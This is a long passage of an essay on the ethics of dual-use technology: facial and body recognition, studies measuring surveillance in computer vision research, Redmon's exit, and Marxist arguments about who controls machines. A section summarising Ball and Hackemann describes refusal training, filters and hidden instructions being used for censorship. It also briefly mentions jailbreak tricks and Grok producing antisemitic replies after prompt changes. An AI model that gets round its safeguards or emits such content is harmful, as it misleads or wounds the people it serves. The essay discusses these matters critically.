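If technologies alter one another's effects, the order in which they arrive also matters. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages began, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, develop an idea Bostrom put forward in 2002 and propose delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The version published in 2024, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renames the principle.

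Sandbrink and colleagues describe three ways in which one technology can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as when a power station captures its own carbon emissions. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does for an engineered virus. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of fossil fuels, provide the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled.

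Weather forecasting fits this scheme well. A cyclone warning is defensive, because it reduces the damage from a warmer climate without altering any power station. Forecasts of wind and sunshine help solar and wind farms replace fossil fuels. Body recognition is harder to place, because it is defensive when it helps police find a bomber but increases risk when it helps them find the organiser of a peaceful march. The scheme therefore cannot classify it without information about the police.

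The proposal also requires that someone can influence the timing. A government can fund a cyclone model without funding a body-recognition model, but it has much less control over a published network design.

### Is facial recognition bad in kind?

Hartzog and Selinger argue that facial recognition does more harm than good wherever it is used. *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) summarises the four reasons they gave in a 2018 essay. People cannot easily hide or change their faces. Governments already have databases that match faces to names, such as driving licence records. Cameras are cheap and widespread. Faces are central to people's identities and social lives.

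*The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) also compares facial recognition with fingerprinting. Taking fingerprints requires physical contact, while police can photograph a whole crowd from a distance without anyone noticing. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs but only 145 million fingerprint records. Selinger and Hartzog conclude that there is no future in which people are "on whole, better off" with facial recognition. In the formula's terms, the technology's value is negative at any realistic probability of abuse.

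This strong claim depends partly on their argument that the probability of abuse would rise, in part because of greater accuracy. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a robbery after a false match and held him for almost 30 hours. More accurate software would prevent some arrests like this, but Selinger and Hartzog argue that it might be more dangerous, because people in power would use it more often. Suppose greater accuracy raises the worth of the invented face-search tool's good uses from 10 to 14, but also raises the probability of abuse from 0.2 to 0.4. The tool's value then falls from 2 to −3.6.

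The other reason is habit. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that the law measures privacy violations against social norms, and that each small intrusion it ignores gets people used to being watched and makes the next one seem normal. Suppose the probability of abuse of the face-search tool is 0.1 in the first year and rises by 0.03 each year. The tool is worth 6 in the first year, nothing in the sixth and −6 in the eleventh, by which time the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. A government that looked only at the first year would adopt the tool, and might find it hard to abandon later. But if abuse levelled off at 0.2, the tool would always be worth having, so the argument works only if the effect of habit is large. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, extends the argument to uses that seem harmless. This version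 is even harder to test, because the damage from an innocent use would appear somewhere else.

Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, objects to facial recognition itself rather than to the balance of its uses. The technology describes faces with numbers and compares them. Stark argues that measuring and sorting bodies in this way has long served to define and rank races, so the technology is "intrinsically socially toxic" whatever its makers intend, and would be even if it made no mistakes. This argument is more convincing about software that labels people by race or gender than about software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. Swin-BIDDS, an example of the second kind, learned from a loss function that compared people's identities and did not refer to race. A matching program can still make more errors with some groups than with others, but that is a separate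 fault and easier to measure.

Stark also argues from the balance of uses. He thinks the benefits of facial recognition are small because other ways of confirming someone's identity work just as well, and he compares using it for this purpose to heating homes with plutonium. He would allow a few tightly regulated exceptions, such as devices for people with impaired sight.

In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, Bambauer replies by asking, "Compared to what?" If police can't search for a face in crime footage, they will rely on eyewitnesses, who make more mistakes, or on informants and on following suspects, which reveal much more about people's private lives. Officers who start with a photograph from the crime scene also have less freedom to choose whom to suspect. And better detection could reduce the need for long prison sentences. Bambauer estimates that about 20% of violent crimes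 in the United States lead to prosecution, and the country compensates with severe punishment.

Bambauer's case depends on police continuing to use the tool mainly in this way, and on legislators shortening sentences, which she admits is far from certain. She also defends a different practice, searching for one face after a crime, whereas Hartzog and Selinger worry most about cameras that continuously identify everyone in public. The first could have a positive value and the second a negative one in the same city, so it may be a mistake to give a single verdict on "facial recognition".

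Some of the case against facial recognition also applies to body recognition. A person's build is hard to change, and Swin-BIDDS can often recognise people in different clothes. But driving licence records don't include body shapes, and the model is still unreliable at long range, though both limits could disappear.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The invented numbers make the calculation look more precise than it could be in practice. *Firms navigating through innovation spaces*, a paper on how companies innovate, uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can work out the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot, and places innovation mostly under uncertainty. Governments have used technology assessment to try to foresee the social consequences of inventions, but *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* finds that it has not delivered such predictions.

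Sandberg gives two examples of how badly people can misjudge an invention. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it for a stealth bomber.

With a break-even point, we don't need to know the exact probability of abuse. In the invented example, we only need to know whether it is above or below 25%. It is probably above 25% if a police force already uses phone records to track journalists.

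Weighing a technology's benefits against its harms does not help when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a surveillance system would do 50 units of harm through lost freedom and could prevent a catastrophe that would do 10,000. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the system's expected value is 100 − 50 = 50. If the chance is 0.1%, it is 10 − 50 = −40. Nobody can tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1% for an invention that does not exist yet, so Bostrom's framework can't settle whether to build the system, although it can help identify what matters.

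One response is to introduce a technology gradually and learn from the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends using precaution to manage how innovations enter use rather than to ban them altogether. This works well for a weather model, because forecasters can run it alongside the old one for a year and compare the two. It works less well for facial recognition if Hartzog and Selinger are right about habit, because a trial would itself make people more used to being watched.

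### Who is harmed, and what rights they have

The total can also be positive when the distribution is unfair. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and a camera network makes 900 slightly safer, which is worth 1 unit each. The police repeatedly stop the other 100, who lose 5 units each. The total is 900 − 500 = 400, but the same 100 people bear the harm every day. Selinger and Hartzog point out that government surveillance has historically fallen mostly on immigrants, religious dissenters, people of colour and the poor.

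Crime is unevenly distributed too, so a ban can also hurt people who are already badly off. Bambauer reports that one in 15 Black Americans was a victim of violent crime in 1993, and one in 80 in 2018. Someone who objects to the camera network on behalf of the 100 residents should find out how many of them it also protects. The calculation can include all this if analysts calculate a separate total for each group, or give extra weight to losses among people who have least. But the choice of weights is a moral judgment that does not come from the formula.

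Rights are harder to include when weighing a technology's good uses against its bad ones. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, examines a right to obscurity, which is roughly a right to remain hard to identify in public. People in ordinary street video are mostly anonymous, but facial recognition names them and lets whoever holds the recordings combine the footage into detailed profiles. If people have a right to obscurity, the police can't justify violating it by pointing out that many others feel safer, any more than a hospital could justify taking one patient's kidneys to save two others.

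Ruling out the uses that violate a right, and then adding up the rest, is more faithful to the idea of a right than giving violations a very large negative score, which a big enough benefit would still outweigh. Ruling out some uses does not make the tool itself wrong. A lost walker who wants to be found, for example, has no complaint against rescuers who use it to search for her. Rights rule out a whole technology only if every use violates them, or if there is no practical way to permit some uses without the others.

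### Is the verdict about the tool or the society?

If the same face-search tool scores +6 in one country and −14 in another, the verdict may seem to be about the countries rather than the tool. The New York Times' *We're banning facial recognition. We're missing the point* (2020) makes a version of this objection. It argues that modern surveillance combines identification, correlation and discrimination, so focusing on one method of identification misunderstands the kind of society that governments and companies are building. A city that bans facial recognition could still track people by their phones.

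But the two tools can also be compared within the same country. Where abuse has a probability of 0.6, the invented weather model is worth +5 and the face-search tool −14. The society is the same in both cases, so the difference of 19 must come from the tools. A grass fire needs both dry grass and a lit match, and it would be odd to say that the match therefore has nothing to do with it. Likewise, the claim that face search is dangerous where courts are weak is about face search as well as courts.

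The objection is stronger against a verdict that leaves out the setting. Someone who calls face search bad without saying where is assuming something about what most societies are like and will be like. Selinger and Hartzog make that assumption openly. They think even a democracy such as the United States has too few safeguards, and they expect the technology to weaken the ones it has.

### From a deployment to a method

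The calculation is most reliable for a specific deployment, because someone can count what happens. A city that runs a camera network can record how many searches officers made, whom they searched for, how many matches were false and what the police did next. The crime-forecasting trials in Los Angeles and Kent produced such figures, though not for the harms of over-policing. Before a system is deployed, analysts have to use figures from similar systems elsewhere, which may have operated under different laws.

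Analysts can list a trained model's likely uses but may not know how common each will be. Sandberg suggests that a technology's effects are easier to anticipate when the risk comes from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. Swin-BIDDS meets at least the first condition. Its defining feature is identifying people at a distance, so it was easy to predict that someone might use it on people who do not want to be identified.

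General-purpose models are harder to judge by the balance of their uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* covers a dispute over whether developers can reduce the risks of AI in the model itself or only in its applications. Critics say controls on models would hamper useful applications while preventing little harm, and the paper describes many of these criticisms as compelling. A company that runs a language model can at least sample its users' requests to estimate how many are harmful, but the inventors of a published network design have no such record of its use.

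Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies the hardest to evaluate, because their effects are unpredictable and often mixed. For one such technology, the Swin Transformer, even a complete list of uses would not be enough, because only the difference that the method makes should count. The design did little for body recognition directly, and helped mainly by making larger images practical. The same test applies to its benefits. WeatherNext 3 forecasts the weather without the Swin design, so forecasting would probably be nearly as good if nobody had invented Swin.

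## Does AI research lean towards surveillance?

Nobody records what people do with the Swin Transformer, but computer vision, the field that produced it, has papers, patents and sponsors that can be studied. Even if a network design favours no use over another, the researchers who develop such designs might work mostly on ways to watch people. Three studies have tried to measure this, and their headline figures are 90%, 5.5% and 44%.

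### From papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced computer vision research into patents. Nature published the finished study in June 2025. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading conference, published from 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Over 99% of the links in the citation records were correct, but the records included only about 78% of all links.

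Six people then went line by line through 100 papers and 100 of the patents that cite them, including the pictures. They recorded the most specific kind of human data each document dealt with.

| Kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
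| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Clark reported for The Register that 90% of papers and 86% of patents extracted data relating to humans, which matches the sum of the top four rows. Just one paper and one patent dealt only with something else. The 90% includes some doubtful cases, such as a paper that counts because it divides a picture of an office into objects. But 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents dealt with bodies or body parts, which is still a large majority.

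Some documents in the "unspecified" row may also involve people. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the classes in its first figure, in tiny print, include "person" and "person sitting". Kalluri and colleagues argue that calling people "objects" lets researchers avoid discussing surveillance. They also searched the 200 documents for any technology that would leave people in full control of their personal data, and found none.

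To cover the whole collection, the researchers had a computer search the patents for nearly 60 words, including "surveillance", "prison" and "pedestrian", and classed any patent containing at least one of them as a surveillance patent. The number of papers cited by such patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. According to the 2023 preprint, patents had cited 664 of the papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents had cited 50% of those, or about 332. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 and 79%, or about 1,838. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number would still have risen 3.5-fold, so most of the increase came from patents citing more computer vision research of every kind.

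The increase in the share is less certain, because the list of words is crude. It includes "hand", "office" and "ad", and a patent needs only one of these somewhere in its text. Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten is a small sample, and if patents became longer over the period, more of them would have matched even if their subjects hadn't changed. A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor used the research, and many patents never become products.

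The pattern is spread across the field. The preprint found that at 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, surveillance patents had cited most of those papers. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers, Abeba Birhane, works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the leading sources of the research behind surveillance patents.

### The same field, counted by task

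Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) found a much smaller figure in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. Working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, they collected about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and used software to identify each paper's task from its title and abstract.

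They counted six tasks as visual surveillance: recognising faces, re-identifying people across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a facial recognition system. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, mentioned at least one of them. The share hardly changed over the five years, and it would have stayed below 7% even if they had included vaguer terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety".

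Acharya and colleagues examined the 100 most common tasks in the 68,400 papers from 2019 for which software found a task. General-purpose tasks, such as detecting objects of any kind, appeared in about half of those papers. Tasks tied to a particular application were much rarer, but the most common of these applications was surveillance of people.

The small field of surveillance research also benefits from the large body of general-purpose research. Papers on person re-identification grew from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and Chinese researchers wrote 56% of those published over the period. The most cited of the 2019 papers reported high accuracy at tracking people across six cameras in a supermarket. Its results suggested that general techniques for training neural networks had contributed more to recent progress than techniques designed for re-identification.

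The 5.5% figure is probably too low. The software processed only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper that mentioned people only in a figure. Acharya and colleagues also deliberately left out vehicle tracking, and they had no access to classified research or unpublished company work.

### Why 90% and 5.5% can both be right

Kalluri and colleagues asked whether a technology can extract data about people. Acharya and colleagues asked whether a paper was about one of six ways of monitoring people. Five imaginary papers show how much the answers to these questions can differ.

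| Imaginary paper | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Following a shopper across six cameras | Human bodies | Surveillance |
| Detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake | Human bodies | Not counted |
| Labelling the furniture in a photograph of an office | Human spaces | Not counted |
| Sharpening blurred photographs | Unspecified | Not counted |
| Counting zebras from the air | Non-human | Not counted |

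Kalluri and colleagues would include three of these papers in their 90%, and Acharya and colleagues only one. The braking system shows the difference best. It has to find human bodies in a street, and "pedestrian" is one of the words Kalluri and colleagues use to identify surveillance patents. The CSET search terms include "person detection" but not "pedestrian detection", so the same paper could count towards the 5.5% if its writer chose a different phrase.

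The two studies also draw on different papers. Every paper in the hand-coded sample came from one prestigious conference and had already been cited in a patent, so these papers were closer to commercial use than average.

The 90% figure shows that the ability to process images of people is normal in this field, so it is hard to blame surveillance on a few bad actors who get hold of innocent research. But the figure does not show how much of the research harms anyone. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance in the neutral sense, then write about its "violence". A car that detects a child and brakes fits their definition, but it protects the child. They argue that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. That is more plausible for street cameras than for a car's braking system.

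The 5.5% figure suggests that few researchers set out to monitor people, and the prevalence of general-purpose tasks supports the view that vision methods are neutral. But a small share of papers can be enough to sustain an industry. If 600 papers a year make re-identification work, the other 60,000 don't make it less effective. Philosophers who think a technology's values come from its designers' purposes will give more weight to the 5.5%, and those who look at what a technology makes easy will give more weight to the 90%.

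Neither figure describes AI research as a whole. Computer vision accounted for about 30% of AI papers in 2019, so the six surveillance tasks appeared in roughly 2% of that year's AI papers, although some research on speech and text also helps people monitor others. Both collections end by 2020, before most of the growth in language models.

### Who pays for the conferences

Garcia and Katirai looked at companies instead of papers. They listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They then searched each sponsor's website, the web and six databases of arms and surveillance companies for evidence of military or surveillance work. They found evidence of military work for 136 sponsors and of surveillance but not military work for another 70, together 44% of the list. About a third of these 206 sponsors did not advertise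 the connection.

The 44% figure doesn't measure the military share of money or research, because a conglomerate with one defence contract counts as much as the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which is also on the list. One of the two researchers did most of the labelling, and they relied mainly on sources in English. They acknowledge that their data can't show that sponsorship causes research to serve military ends. A sponsorship package at one of the conferences cost between £5,000 and £17,500 in 2020, which pays for a stand and a chance to meet recruits but is unlikely to buy control of a research programme.

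Jathan Sadowski of Monash University makes a stronger causal claim in a commentary that Nature published with the study by Kalluri and colleagues. According to Clark, Sadowski argues that the interests of large corporations, armies and police forces drive the field's focus on human data, rather than merely coinciding with it. He wants policies that block the flow of research to the surveillance industry.

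The American intelligence funding behind Swin-BIDDS is some evidence that AI research leans towards surveillance. But researchers also have other reasons to study people. Phone owners mostly want good pictures of their families, and car manufacturers need their cars to avoid pedestrians. Surveillance companies rarely sponsored the conferences before about 2014, when deep learning made facial recognition much more accurate. We would expect this if the companies were following the research, so it is only weak evidence that they were steering it.

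Research grants probably have more influence than conference sponsorship. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes military funding of AI research as a form of enlistment. Military money is so common in the field that even critics receive it. Gururaja, one of the paper's researchers, acknowledges that it pays for part of his other work.

### Joseph Redmon leaves the field

Joseph Redmon is the best-known computer scientist to have stopped his research because of what others did with it. In 2016 he introduced YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", a program that finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. It was fast enough for live video, and a later version could process about 45 images a second.

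Redmon and Farhadi (2018) ended *YOLOv3*, a technical report on their object detector, by asking what people would do with such detectors. They hoped that most would do harmless things, like counting zebras or tracking a cat around the house. But they noted that many vision researchers worked for Google and Facebook, and that the military was another major funder of the field. They disclosed in a footnote that the US Office of Naval Research and Google had funded their own work. They concluded that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

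In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ..." (quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the argument in which Redmon announced that he had quit computer vision research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just begun to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of those effects. Redmon gave his own experience as an example. Grosse replied that predicting social effects is difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon said it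 was "a really bad argument" that researchers needn't think about the effects because doing so is hard and others could do it for them.

Others thought leaving was the wrong response. Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, said Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness. Some suggested that he work only on medical images.

After Redmon left, three other developers released a fourth version of YOLO the same year, and more versions followed. *Gold-YOLO* (2023), the paper presenting one of these later versions, lists its likely effects, which include earlier diagnosis of disease and safer self-driving cars, but also target recognition for drones and military reconnaissance. Its developers promise to make every effort to prevent military use. They don't explain how, and it is hard to see what they could do once other people can copy the design from a published paper.

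Redmon has since returned to research. According to his website, he now works at the research institute Ai2 on OlmoEarth, a computer vision project that analyses observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. Soldiers also study images of the Earth, so this work could still be misused, but harmless uses are more likely than they were for a general detector that finds people in video.

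### A fairness contest and a minefield

Facial recognition tends to be less accurate for people who aren't white. In 2020, researchers ran a contest for programs that reduced bias by gender and skin colour, which attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. According to the official report, *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020), the contest ran from April to July, and entrants then handed in their code with instructions for reproducing their results.

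AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company later renamed Oosto, provided the prizes of €1,000 for the winner and €500 each for second and third place, and helped label the photographs. According to Garcia and Katirai, its main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory, where Amnesty International has described the use of facial recognition on Palestinians as "automated apartheid". They argue that a company that monitors Arab communities has an obvious interest in software that works well on darker skin.

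AnyVision had a motive to use the contest entries, but that does not show that it used any of them. Fairer software also protects people, since false matches have led American police to arrest innocent Black men. Fewer errors help a man the police would have mistaken for a robber, but harm a man they want to follow because of his politics. Whether the contest did more good than harm therefore depends on who runs the improved software, and an entrant could have found out who the sponsor's clients were.

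Garcia and Katirai's other example, landmine detection, leads to a different result. Landmines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, and 90% of the victims were civilians. In one project, researchers used drones to film honeybees trained to gather near traces of explosives, and vision software to find the bees in the footage. In another, researchers created artificial microwave images to train software that detects buried mines. NATO funded both projects through its science programme. An army could also use these tools to clear a path for an attack.

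The wishes of the people a technology affects are a better guide here than who funds it. The mine researchers took money from a military alliance, while the entrants in the fairness contest competed for small prizes from a private company, so the mine researchers look more compromised if judged only by their funding. But farmers who live beside a minefield want someone to find the mines, whereas people at a checkpoint rarely ask for better facial recognition. Garcia and Katirai accept that looking only at sponsors can obscure legitimate civilian uses.

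### Alignment research and censorship

Even research on making AI safe can serve bad ends. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that its methods work for whoever chooses those values.

To stop its chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, a company can collect examples of such requests and train the model to decline them. If someone adds questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre to the examples, the same procedure censors that subject too. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

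Ball and Hackemann identify similar dual uses at every stage of building a language model. Developers filter the training data to remove pornography or spam, and could also remove a historical event. This is expensive but thorough, because the model never learns the information. After training, they can adjust the model with human ratings, and could select raters who share one ideology. Once the model is running, they can change its answers within minutes through hidden instructions and automatic filters. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

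Low-effort methods can also go wrong. Elon Musk publicly promised to correct answers he disagreed with from his chatbot Grok. Changes to its hidden instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Better alignment methods would have given Musk more precise control, which is why Ball and Hackemann worry about progress in their own field.

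They discuss two opposing objections. Some people might conclude that alignment research should stop, since nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content, and tricks that get round a chatbot's restrictions can help people in repressive countries find information. Others might think the danger is exaggerated, since a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done. But a ban alone leaves citizens without a chatbot, whereas alignment methods let a government offer them a useful one that avoids certain subjects, which is probably a more effective form of control.

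Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and have been linked to suicides. Stopping now would also hardly hinder censors, who could keep using the methods already published. They would prefer more competition between models, disclosure of how companies train them, and tests that detect what a model withholds even when its maker does not cooperate. Such tests let researchers oppose a misuse without abandoning the field.

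### Would someone else have built it?

Researchers often defend their work by saying that someone else would have done it if they had refused. The history of the object detector YOLO seems to support them. Suppose a new detector does 100 units of good and 30 units of harm each year, and a rival would otherwise have produced an equally good one a year later. The inventor is responsible for that extra year of effects, a net gain of 70 units, and not for everything that people do with detectors afterwards.

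This calculation applies to benefits as well as harms. If somebody else would have invented the detector, its inventor also deserves little credit for the diseases doctors detect with it. A researcher who lists earlier diagnosis as an achievement but dismisses drone targeting as inevitable is using two standards.

The defence also concerns only the outcome, and people can be to blame for taking part in something that would have happened without them. If three thieves carry off a piano that two could have managed, each can truthfully say that his help made no difference, but all three stole it. Being replaceable is a reason to blame a researcher less for the consequences, but it does not make joining a project with a wrong purpose acceptable.

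The defence that someone else would have done the work is stronger for a researcher who invents a network design than for one who assembles the data and trains the model that identifies people. Hundreds of groups could have found the general techniques that improved person re-identification, but far fewer could have assembled a collection of photographs like the one behind Swin-BIDDS.

It also becomes less convincing if many researchers refuse together. Redmon thought nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers considered its dangers. That is doubtful, because researchers in many countries work on it. Chinese institutions produce more than a third of the world's papers on visual surveillance, so a boycott by American universities would leave most of the work untouched. Refusal might still slow projects that need scarce skills. Birhane recommends conscientious objection and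 collective protest to cancel surveillance projects, along with studying the field's ethics and informing the public.

Believing that a technology is inevitable makes it more likely, because people who believe this don't try to prevent it. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), graduate students in computer vision describe raising ethical concerns with established researchers. The students inferred from the answers that the researchers saw the tools as inevitable and thought ethics consisted mainly of small improvements. Some researchers also warned them that colleagues might see them as "merely" the "ethics person" and undervalue their technical skills. Students without secure jobs have more to lose by objecting than professors do, so they have a better excuse for staying silent.

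Foresight matters as much as influence. Grosse was right that social effects are hard to predict, but they are much easier to predict for a model that recognises people from drones than for a network design. Trusilo and Danks's proposed standard of reasonable foresight probably covers much of computer vision, because in most of the hand-coded papers the researchers themselves described or demonstrated uses on people.

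van Miltenburg quotes a modest standard from the language researchers Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit. They accept that researchers may not be directly responsible for unintended consequences, but think they can acknowledge the risks, make others aware of them and lead an informed discussion. To the respondent who compared language software to a hammer or a kitchen sink, van Miltenburg replies that society pays academics to acquire knowledge, so they should ask what kind of society their work helps to create. Another respondent said that nobody has to use AI. But those who avoid it can still suffer from what other people do with it. This is even clearer with cameras, since a passer-by doesn't choose to use the system that identifies her.

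Many researchers do not meet even this standard. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the first statements that NeurIPS required, which found that most were superficial and focused on the benefits. The author guidelines of ICML, another leading conference, allow a short stock sentence where the effects are well known. Surveillance is now a well-known effect of computer vision, so a researcher could read this as permission not to mention it.

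A warning matters most when it affects a decision the researcher still controls, such as which problem to work on, whose money to accept, whose pictures to collect or whether to release the trained weights. Myers and colleagues warned about privacy, but they cannot choose which photographs a police force later loads into its gallery.

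## Is the real question who owns and runs the system?

A police force and a mountain rescue team with the same body-recognition model choose different people's photographs for its gallery. Perhaps critics of AI should therefore stop arguing about the software and look only at who owns and runs it, which is similar to an argument people made about looms.

### Marx on machines and their owners

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx argues that workers who attacked machines chose the wrong target. He describes how weavers in 17th-century Leiden rioted against a loom that let one person weave several ribbons at once, until the town council banned it. In Hamburg, the senate had the loom burned in public. In the early 19th century, English workers in the Luddite movement wrecked power looms. Marx thought workers needed time and experience to distinguish between machinery and "its employment by capital",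 meaning its use by owners who hire workers to make a profit.

One of his examples is a carpet factory that spends £6,000 a year, half of it on raw material and half on 100 workers at £30 each. The owner dismisses 50 workers and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine that lets the other 50 process as much raw material as before. If the machine is still working a year later, the owner can keep the £1,500. Now suppose that the 100 workers own the factory. They live on less for a year to pay for the machine, and after that each can earn £30 for half the hours. The machine saves the same amount of labour in both cases, but different people benefit.

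Marx did not think this distinction excused anyone. The economists he was attacking also said that the machine itself was harmless, but they used this to dismiss workers' complaints and to treat critics of factory owners as enemies of progress. He answered with a courtroom speech by Bill Sikes, the burglar in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. Sikes blames the knife for a traveller's cut throat without mentioning his own part in it, then warns the jury that abolishing knives would throw everyone back into barbarism. A police chief makes much the same defence when he answers a complaint about a camera network by talking about finding lost children.

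### Chiang and Doctorow

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in a 2021 podcast interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", a remark quoted in Downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), Chiang imagines an AI that does exactly what it is told and asks whether we would want ExxonMobil to have it. He then imagines one that ignores orders and does what is best for the world, and says no corporation would buy it. If he is right, better engineering can't solve the problem. Companies do sell chatbots that refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a bomb. But that refusal doesn't interfere with an oil company's business, so it is weak evidence that a company would buy software that refused to help it find oil.

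*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) illustrates Chiang's view with an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give a doctor more time to listen to patients, or the practice's managers could give her five times as many patients and dismiss her four colleagues. The essay attributes the difference to market incentives.

In *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture from late 2025, the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow gives a similar example. He imagines a hospital whose radiologists each check 100 X-rays a day. The hospital could use AI for a second opinion, which might slow them to 98 a day but catch more tumours. Or it could dismiss nine in ten of them and have the rest check the AI's diagnoses. If the number of X-rays stayed the same, each remaining radiologist would have 1,000 a day, or about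 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, down from almost five minutes. Doctorow adds that the radiologist would also be blamed for whatever the AI missed.

Cory Doctorow calls the overworked radiologist a "reverse centaur", a person who assists a machine. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) uses this distinction to explain why some people love working with AI while others describe it as an ordeal.

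Who owns the software doesn't matter much in either medical example. The hospital and the practice may only rent it, and it matters more who decides how staff will use it. The effects in both examples also depend on what the software can do. Doctorow argued to Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, that AI's abilities matter less than the investment bubble and the new working arrangements around it. But if the software were reliably better than any radiologist, patients would have little reason to object to the second arrangement, and only the radiologists would lose. If it often missed tumours, patients would die under the same arrangement.

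### Interests inside the machine

Chiang and Doctorow both go further than saying that ownership matters. Doctorow says that companies create and fund AI tools expressly to turn workers into reverse centaurs. In October 2026 Chiang told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see the reverse. He finds it useful to think of AI as Ali Alkhatib does, as a political artefact "through and through" whose purpose is to move authority from individuals to central powers. He reasons that AI's promoters call it just a tool, like a hammer, yet insist that it will transform society as no hammer could.

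The philosopher Herbert Marcuse held an older version of this view. Feenberg, in *A neutralidade da tecnologia*, explains that for Marcuse, machines designed under capitalism raise output but also impose control from above, so the aim of controlling workers is built into them. On an assembly line, for example, whoever sets the line's speed sets the pace for every worker. Feenberg also finds a puzzle in Marcuse's hope that a socialist society could rebuild existing technology for its own ends, since this seems to require that the technology be neutral after all.

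The puzzle is less serious if the components are neutral and the bias is in the system built from them. Engineers can reuse an assembly line's electric motors and conveyor belts in a workshop where each team sets its own pace, though they would have to redesign the line. A critic of a police camera network can likewise object to its design without objecting to the Swin Transformer.

### A machine for ending strikes

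Marx gives a good example for testing whether the machine or its owner was at fault. He says one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to give employers weapons against workers' revolts, and he puts the self-acting mule at the head of them. Earlier spinning mules needed skilled men to operate them. The self-acting version did more of the work itself, so mill owners could dismiss most of the men and keep adolescents and children.

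There is good evidence that some employers adopted machines to control workers. Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, welcomed the self-acting mule as "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a government commission that he had introduced self-acting machine tools because of the long engineers' strikes of 1851. He cut his workforce of adult men from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Both men were on the employers' side, so their testimony is hard to dismiss as union propaganda.

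The mule's design is more ambiguous. The feature that let owners replace skilled spinners also saved labour, which would be useful to anyone who wanted cheap yarn. Miller's test is whether a design has features that no innocent purpose could justify, and the mule's does not.

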